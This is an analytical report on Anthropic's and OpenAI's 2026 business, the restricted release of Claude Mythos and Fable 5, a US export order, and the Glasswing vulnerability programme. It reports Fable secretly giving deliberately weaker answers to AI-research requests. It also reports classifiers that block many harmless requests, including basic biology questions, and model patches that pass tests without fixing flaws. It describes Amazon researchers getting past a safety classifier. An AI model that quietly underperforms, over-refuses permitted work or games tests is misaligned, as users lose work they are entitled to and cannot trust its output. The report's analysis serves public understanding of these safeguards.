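Anthropic has spread its business more widely than OpenAI, and from an earlier stage. It sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and buys compute from all three. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cites a count by The Information in which Amazon and Google account for more than $300 billion of Anthropic's deals over about ten years. Both have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft invested $5 billion in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to spend at least $30 billion on Azure. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX.

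Anthropic sells Claude through three clouds, so no single cloud company can keep it from the others' customers. OpenAI lacked that freedom until April 2026. Having several suppliers also helps Anthropic bargain before it signs a contract, but it helps much less afterwards, because Anthropic must pay most of what it has promised even if demand falls. Moving work between suppliers is also difficult because Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips need different software. Having several suppliers didn't prevent Anthropic's shortage in the spring of 2026, when most of the industry was short of chips.

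OpenAI can now sell its models almost anywhere, but it took on similar obligations. It promised $250 billion to Microsoft in the deal that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, and $100 billion to Amazon alongside Amazon's $50 billion investment. It has to sell far more of its models to meet these commitments.

### What competition authorities found

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Without accusing anyone of breaking the law, the staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers, leave other developers with less access to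 compute, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered only whether the partnerships counted as mergers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, so it couldn't open a merger investigation. It added that this decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership. In 2024 it had closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. All these findings predate the largest contracts, and a test of who controls a company is badly suited to assessing an agreement that limits where the company can sell.

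The suppliers' defence is that nobody else could have provided the money and chips. Parekh estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion or more, which is more than OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year. Few companies can invest on that scale, and without them the most capable models would probably have arrived later or come only from Google.

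That justifies the investment better than the exclusivity. In 2019 Microsoft may well have needed exclusive rights to make investing in an unproven lab worthwhile. By 2026 it was willing to keep supplying OpenAI without them, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, invested $30 billion even though it had no cloud service on which to resell the models. Even so, Amazon's arrival as a rival supplier, rather than a regulator's ruling, brought OpenAI's models to other clouds.

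## Why Claude Mythos was held back and how it was then sold

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic could sell its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its best model, on April 7, the company offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Nine weeks later Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, at twice the price of Opus, which had been its best model on general sale. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had lacked the chips to serve Mythos in April, or that it was using the danger to advertise the model.

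### The leaked draft and the April announcement

The public first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had mistakenly left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about the model, in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on March 26 that the draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Anthropic planned to let organisations use the model early so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

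In the draft post, Anthropic also gave cost as a reason for holding Mythos back. It called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic wrote the post for publication, so it evidently wasn't hiding the cost. The draft is good evidence that in March both cost and danger were obstacles to a general release.

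In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview said the decision to hold the model back was "largely due to" its cybersecurity skills. In Anthropic's tests, the model had, without human help, found and exploited "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

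Anthropic also noted that its safety framework hadn't required it to withhold the model. Its managers chose to, and the word "largely" means they may have had other reasons.

### The case that Mythos was too dangerous to sell

Anyone who finds a software flaw can fix it or use it to break in. A fix takes time to write and more time to reach every computer that needs it, while an attacker can start as soon as an exploit works. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone on April 7, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, and attackers would have needed less time. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* argues that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth.

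Anthropic later found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. This speed matters because many computers go without an update for weeks after a flaw becomes public. Amodei has also said that Mythos found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Both figures come from Anthropic, which decided to hold the model back. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, before announcing it, but that by May other outside analysis had suggested the advance might be smaller than advertised.

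A smaller advance would weaken the case for withholding Mythos, since attackers could get most of the same help from models already on sale, but it wouldn't show that Mythos was harmless. The most useful test would be to give Mythos and its public rivals the same unpatched software, time and budget, then count the exploits that worked.

Anthropic's claim of danger was also fairly narrow, and the company would probably have claimed more if it had only wanted to sound frightening. In the same document, it judged that the risk of someone using Mythos to develop new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It described Mythos as the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended, but warned that its rare failures could be very concerning.

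OpenAI's behaviour somewhat supports the danger explanation. It also allowed only vetted researchers, government partners and companies unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models, even though it was telling investors that it had plenty of compute, so a compute shortage can't easily explain the decision. But OpenAI may have been copying a successful piece of publicity, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the shortage explanation than against the publicity one.

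### The case that Anthropic lacked the chips

Anthropic was short of compute in April. It had tightened subscribers' limits two weeks earlier and was struggling to keep Claude online. The Financial Times reported that a wider release of Mythos would wait until Anthropic could serve it reliably.

OpenAI made the same argument to some of its investors in a note about its lead in computing capacity, which it sent in the week of the Mythos announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes the note. "Compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote, according to the version of Bloomberg's story in The Edge Singapore. OpenAI cited Ben Thompson, an independent analyst, who had suggested that a lack of compute may have influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. Because OpenAI was repeating an outsider's inference, its note adds almost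 nothing to Thompson's argument.

Amodei denied that Anthropic held Mythos back because of resources, and Lee describes the company's position as purely about safety. "Purely" is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, in which Anthropic made lower running costs a condition of general release. It is also stronger than the system card's "largely".

A shortage of chips alone doesn't explain the form of the restriction. A lab with too few chips can raise the price until demand matches supply, or limit how much each customer uses. It would want the customers who pay most, whatever their purpose. Anthropic instead chose organisations that look after important software and forbade them to use Mythos for anything else, so a bank couldn't pay to use it for ordinary programming. The rule reduced usage, but a quota would have done that too and let Anthropic charge more.

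Anthropic's conduct in June also suggests that the shortage wasn't the whole reason. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) explains that subscriptions would include Fable 5 for only two weeks after its launch, and that from June 23 subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to put it back. Anthropic was still short of chips, yet this time it opened the model to everyone and rationed it by price. The obvious difference is that it now had safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, because the new model cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview and Anthropic had rented SpaceX's data centre in the meantime.

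Even if Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was dangerous, the shortage affects how much the company gave up by doing so. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus and less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview cost customers over four times as much as Opus. Suppose a chip serving Opus earns $8 an hour, which is close to the rough estimate for Anthropic's customer-serving chips, and Mythos costs exactly four times as much as Opus for the same amount of text.

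| Chip time Mythos needs, compared with Opus | Earnings per chip-hour | Monthly revenue lost by leaving 10,000 chips on Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | $8 | Nothing |
| Twice as much | $16 | About $58 million |

Opus customers were waiting for any spare chips, so withholding Mythos could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money or none, depending on how efficiently Mythos ran. Anthropic hasn't published that information. The April decision is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose money for its stated reason, even if that reason was sincere.

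### The case that the warnings were publicity

Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, which covers the leak and the release that followed, asks whether "most dangerous" has become a new way of saying "most powerful". Businesses want to try a model that worries governments and banks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The leaked file that exposed Mythos was stored alongside plans for a private retreat where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude abilities.

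The publicity explanation accounts well for the way Anthropic talked about Mythos, but less well for the decision not to sell it. An ordinary launch with record test scores would also have brought headlines, along with revenue. The leaked warnings are weak evidence either way, because Anthropic wrote them before it knew they would leak but meant them for the public.

Several of the facts fit more than one explanation. Anthropic's high price for Mythos Preview may reflect the cost of running the model or a wish to keep it scarce. The June release followed both new safeguards and new chips, so its timing is consistent with Anthropic having held the model back for safety or for lack of chips. Internal documents could help distinguish between these two explanations. If Anthropic forecast in March that it would have enough chips for a general release, the shortage explanation would be wrong. If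 its safeguards were ready in April and it waited for chips anyway, the safety explanation would be much weaker.

On the published evidence, the model's danger best explains who received Mythos and what they could do with it. The shortage probably made the decision to hold it back easier and may have lengthened the wait. Anthropic surely noticed the benefit of the publicity, but nothing published shows that it would have sold the model to everyone if there had been no publicity to gain.

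### Fable 5 and the requests it passes on

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to the partners that already had Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which kept all the safeguards, went on general sale. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

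A programming job that uses two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $30 on Fable 5 and $15 on Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that a more intelligent model can still cost less per task. That is true of Fable if it finishes the job with less than half the tokens Opus needs, or if it saves expensive human time. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called Fable the best model available to the public but said readers would often not need to pay for it, since Opus was cheaper and faster.

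Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each request and answer. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a message about the change. This protects mostly strangers who might otherwise suffer an attack, but it inconveniences customers with legitimate work in the same fields, such as a security engineer checking a company's own code.

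When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Anthropic openly accepted many such mistakes with Fable. It set Fable's classifiers to react to requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch.

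Anthropic's stated reason for this caution was that it let the company make the model's other abilities widely available. The commercial reason is nearly the same, since without the classifiers Anthropic would have had to keep the model from most of its customers. The classifiers were somewhat inconvenient for Anthropic but gave it access to a large market. The commercial benefit doesn't make them less effective, and it gave Anthropic a reason to spend money on them. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these protections.

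The classifiers also flag distillation, the practice of training another model on Fable's answers. Flagging it protects Anthropic's business much more directly, since distillation lets a rival copy an expensive model cheaply. It also has some safety value, because the copy wouldn't have Anthropic's safeguards.

### The hidden limit on AI research

At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers when users asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the system that trains a large model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Users received no notice when this happened.

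Anthropic described the limit in Fable's long system card, but a customer who hadn't read that document couldn't tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable had made it look bad, or publish a comparison of models whose results were skewed by the hidden limit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the limit "shockingly hostile". Robert Scoble, a technology blogger, said he had never seen AI developers so angry about a major release.

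The limit has a real safety argument behind it. AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous models before anyone has learned to control them, and Anthropic had reported in April that it was less confident about Mythos on this point than about any earlier model. But the limit also slowed Anthropic's competitors, who most want help building advanced models, while Anthropic kept using its own models for research.

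The secrecy itself is harder to defend. People who know that a filter has stopped them can try new wording, which is a reason to keep any filter secret. But that reason applies at least as well to hackers and people seeking biological weapons, and Anthropic told those users when it had passed their requests to a weaker model, while hiding only the limit that mainly affected researchers and rivals.

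The protest soon led Anthropic to change how it applied the limit, but not to end it. Fable would now refuse such requests openly or hand them to a less capable model, with a notice in either case. The Batch still objected, comparing the policy to Microsoft forbidding people to build rival software on Windows. By November, however, Anthropic was advertising the latest Fable as well suited to machine-learning experiments, which suggests at least that it wanted customers who run them.

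### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

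The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

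Anthropic later tested the method on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers had bypassed a filter without reaching the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

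Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amazon was an odd source of trouble for Anthropic, because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models. The order stopped Amazon's sales of Fable and threatened the value of its Anthropic stake, which had supplied more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon's investment in OpenAI could raise suspicion of a commercial motive, but acting on it would have cost Amazon a lot of money.

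Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps comparing its product to a weapon should expect some government to believe it.

Others saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. If Anthropic's warnings in April were partly marketing, that marketing hurt the company in June. But the harm is weak evidence of its motives in April, because it could hardly have expected an order of this kind. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also in The Batch, no government intervention had previously led a company to suspend general access to a model.

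Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5: all customers. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| June 12 | Nobody |
| June 26 | Government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and on the three clouds soon after |

Anthropic lost 18 full days of Fable sales, but customers could still pay for Opus 4.8, and many must have done so, which reduced the direct loss. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit, so the missing sales can't explain why its growth slowed in the third. Any lasting damage would have come from customers who no longer trusted that an American model would be available when they needed it. Foreign businesses had the most reason to worry. Anthropic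 had confidentially filed to sell shares earlier that month, and its investors now had to consider that the government could take its best product off the market in an evening.

To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic itself said that much weaker models could do everything the blocked method had exposed, so the change added very little safety and was mainly useful for helping to end the ban. Commercial pressure made this safeguard stricter, which made the product less useful to paying customers.

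Anthropic also promised government agencies earlier access to its most capable future models and a significant share of compute for testing them. Subscribers could again use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7. Anthropic then extended this to July 12, after which they would have to buy credits to use the model.

### Thirty days of customer data

Many businesses buy AI on "zero data retention" terms, under which the supplier deletes their prompts and the model's answers straight away. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping this material for 30 days. It announced the rule at launch and said it would use the data to detect misuse and would never train models on it without permission.

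The rule protects against attacks that no single request reveals. A hacker might ask for a harmless-looking piece of code on Monday and another on Thursday from a different account, and only someone who can see both requests will recognise the attack. Anthropic said some misuse had involved logins stolen from business customers, and it could hardly detect such misuse without monitoring those customers' traffic. The rule caused problems for banks, hospitals and law firms, whose privacy rules often forbid suppliers from storing client information. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

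The policy is one of the better costly signals in the episode. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and it acknowledged in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It had computing capacity to sell but was turning away some of its best buyers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, and he lists it with disappointing Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter.

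Anthropic kept the data retention requirement for less than three months. In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts. In early September, after talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and automated checks run on it there. Customers can also decide who reviews suspicious cases.

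Anthropic developed the new system because customers complained, and if it works, it will keep most of the protection of 30-day retention without most of the drawbacks. But Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from later in the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in the meantime. In November the system was still not generally available and the exception still applied. Anthropic had therefore given up 30-day retention for some customers before the replacement was ready, after calling it necessary for catching sophisticated misuse. Established businesses are probably less likely than anonymous users to carry out attacks, but Anthropic had cited the use of their stolen logins as one of the threats that justified the rule.

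The timing and the discussions with customers strongly suggest commercial pressure. Anthropic hasn't said how many customers have the exception or what other monitoring covers them, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up.

### The models in November 2026

Anthropic has since updated both models twice. In September it released Fable 5.1 at the same base price but with a 75% cut in the charge for rereading text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November it released Fable 5.2 and lowered the base price too.

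| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | More than $20 / $100 |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 |

AI agents often reread the same material, and this accounts for a large part of their cost. An agent that rereads a 500,000-token project 100 times processes 50 million tokens. This would cost $400 at Fable 5.2's normal input price, but it costs $10 at the special rate of 20 cents per million tokens.

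Fable 5.2 is available to individual subscribers and businesses, and through the three large cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model still passes many sensitive requests to weaker models, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic has adjusted its safeguards to catch fewer harmless biology questions. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through verification programmes, and Mythos 5.2 remains limited to vetted users.

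Anthropic's cheaper models now have the abilities it withheld in April. On a test in which models rediscover known software flaws, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public and recommends it for most everyday work, so the company now relies much more on safeguards than on a list of approved customers.

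## Security partnerships at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, it had to choose who could use it. OpenAI soon faced the same choice with its own models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now give approved defenders, the people who protect software and networks, a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

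Defenders need these versions because much of their work looks like an attack. Security engineers often have to write code that exploits a flaw to show that it is serious, and the ordinary safeguards block requests for such code. The programmes also bring the labs into close contact with banks, governments and large technology companies, which are among the customers the labs most want.

### Who joined Project Glasswing

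Anthropic chose the first members itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Mythos, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source software.

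Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for members to use Mythos. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In return, members took on a weak obligation to share information and good practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws members had fixed.

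On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The US government had some influence over the programme's growth. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* cites a late April Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access. Anthropic consulted the government before the June expansion.

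In August Anthropic began offering the security abilities of Mythos 5 through other security companies' products. It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted security teams less restricted versions of cheaper models. Organisations now apply for one of three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

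| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

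Existing Glasswing members moved into the third tier. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption.

The second tier, Red Team Access, removes much of the protection. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards for Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Those for Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but for most attacks the main protection is its judgment about whom to admit.

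### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI sells the public a version of each model with strict safeguards and vets people who apply for a less restricted one. Early in May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. They can use it to look for flaws, study malware and write code that proves a flaw is real. The model still refuses to steal passwords or write malware. Other vetted users get a different version of GPT-5.5 to help them understand unfamiliar code and review patches.

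OpenAI also helped federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies sign up. At first, its approach was more open than Anthropic's, because anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while people outside Anthropic's chosen group couldn't use Mythos at all. The difference narrowed considerably in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale.

### "Fear-based marketing"

In April Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach to Mythos "fear-based marketing". Days later, OpenAI restricted its own cyber model. AppSec Santa (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4-Cyber and dates the restriction to April 30. It also quotes a headline in which TechCrunch accused OpenAI of doing what it had just criticised.

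OpenAI's restriction undermines any suggestion that Anthropic had no good reason to limit access. OpenAI was already vetting defenders when Altman spoke, so any objection to restricted access itself also applied to his own company. The restriction doesn't refute his remark, though, because a company can exaggerate a real danger to sell a product.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give some independent evidence of how far Anthropic exaggerated. The institute ran both companies' models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, which is too few runs to show which is better. No model before Mythos had completed it, so Anthropic was right that Mythos had reached a new level of ability. But Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to catch up, and OpenAI needed about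 three weeks. The short lead made it more urgent for defenders to start work, but it also meant that withholding Mythos gave them less time than Anthropic had suggested.

Both companies benefit from restricting access. Each can describe its model as so powerful that customers need approval to use it, and gets to know the governments and infrastructure companies that apply. OpenAI gave up few sales because the public could still buy access to GPT-5.5.

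### What Glasswing found

By far the largest number comes from the partners' own software. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, including more than 33,000 of critical or high severity, according to Todd and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Todd adds that the total comes from a survey of only some partners, and that fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have fixed thousands without telling anyone, so outsiders can't calculate a repair rate.

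More is known about open-source software, where Anthropic runs the searches itself and reports the results to the people who maintain each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which were as follows on November 2.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
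| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside review. Only 1,862 came from the group the firms had checked, so as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws had not yet reached maintainers. Some of those flaws are duplicates of problems maintainers already knew about.

Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let attackers crash machines remotely. It found another in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Repairing flaws like these protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never paid Anthropic.

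### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been comparing these results with Anthropic's claims since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down all 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Another 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

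The ledger's count of 217 means that maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, while Anthropic's total of 629 gives 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the 217 includes only those the ledger marks as "fixed". The ledger's count may be lower because it keeps a flaw's details secret until the end of its disclosure window, the time maintainers have before publication.

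The higher figure is the better estimate of repairs, and it weakens one of VulnCheck's main criticisms. VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes between September and November and concluded that repairs had stalled. But the higher figure rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It was 97 in May, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), so maintainers have released roughly 100 fixes a month since then.

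But VulnCheck is right about the size of the gap. While maintainers fixed those 208 flaws, Anthropic's models found another 11,813 possible ones, or about 57 for every fix. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already sent, although many will not need a fix. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, as Cornelißen points out, because it sells data about software flaws.

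### How serious the flaws are

Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer can each rate the severity of a flaw in the ledger. In September Garrity found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better than Claude whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also play down faults in their own work. If the maintainers' ratings are right, the early counts of "thousands" of severe flaws that Anthropic announced were probably too high wherever they relied on Claude's ratings.

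Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but those firms reviewed only a sixth of the findings. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe, so the rest may be of lower quality. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a tool that countless devices use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic this autumn through a service that skips the outside firms' review. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, curl had rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. These results show how much work the outside firms save maintainers. They don't test the 94.2% rate, because those firms didn't review the reports, although VulnCheck treats the results as evidence against it.

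VulnCheck also argues that attackers have hardly used the flaws. It attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is weak evidence that Mythos was harmless, because the attackers didn't have Mythos. The project was also meant to let defenders find flaws first and keep them secret until they had a fix, and few attackers will ever exploit a flaw handled that way.

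### Why finding outruns fixing

Anthropic mainly needs more chips to search more code, but a person must then reproduce each possible flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to understand the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it, and users must then install the update. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Delay wastes more work, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic's report arrived.

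Anthropic did not reply to Poireault before his article appeared. Its general explanation is that human review is the bottleneck, and that patches are a reliable but slow measure of progress. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces its solution, a free scanner for projects that ask for one. Kovacs notes in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) that the scanner sends its reports without human review. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving maintainers to check the reports. Those who use the scanner have agreed to this. But according to a passage reposted on longform.social, several maintainers had told Anthropic in the spring that they had no spare capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

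AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to close the gap. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked models from both labs' defender programmes to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix. They often closed one route to the flaw and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The models would probably have done better on easier flaws.

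Software owners fix flaws much faster when they also pay to find them. In May, Anthropic said business customers had used Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests fixes, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, CyberScoop reported. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had sent them. The businesses had staff whose job was to fix the code, and they could choose which flaws to look at.

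This comparison raises doubts about the form of Anthropic's help. It offered $135 million in credits, which pay for more use of Claude, and $4 million in cash at launch, which can pay people. The cash would employ 20 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. Credits also cost Anthropic less than the same amount of cash. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute spending. If Mythos was about as profitable as its other models, $100 million of credits would cost Anthropic around $48 million. During the spring shortage, it also gave up whatever the chips used to serve those credits could have earned from paying customers.

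EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gives the number of patches as 629, and no newer count had appeared by the end of November. It also reports that Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure window for severe flaws, starting in January 2027. A short window encourages quick repairs, but attackers could learn about an unpatched flaw if an overloaded maintainer misses the deadline.

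### What the labs gain

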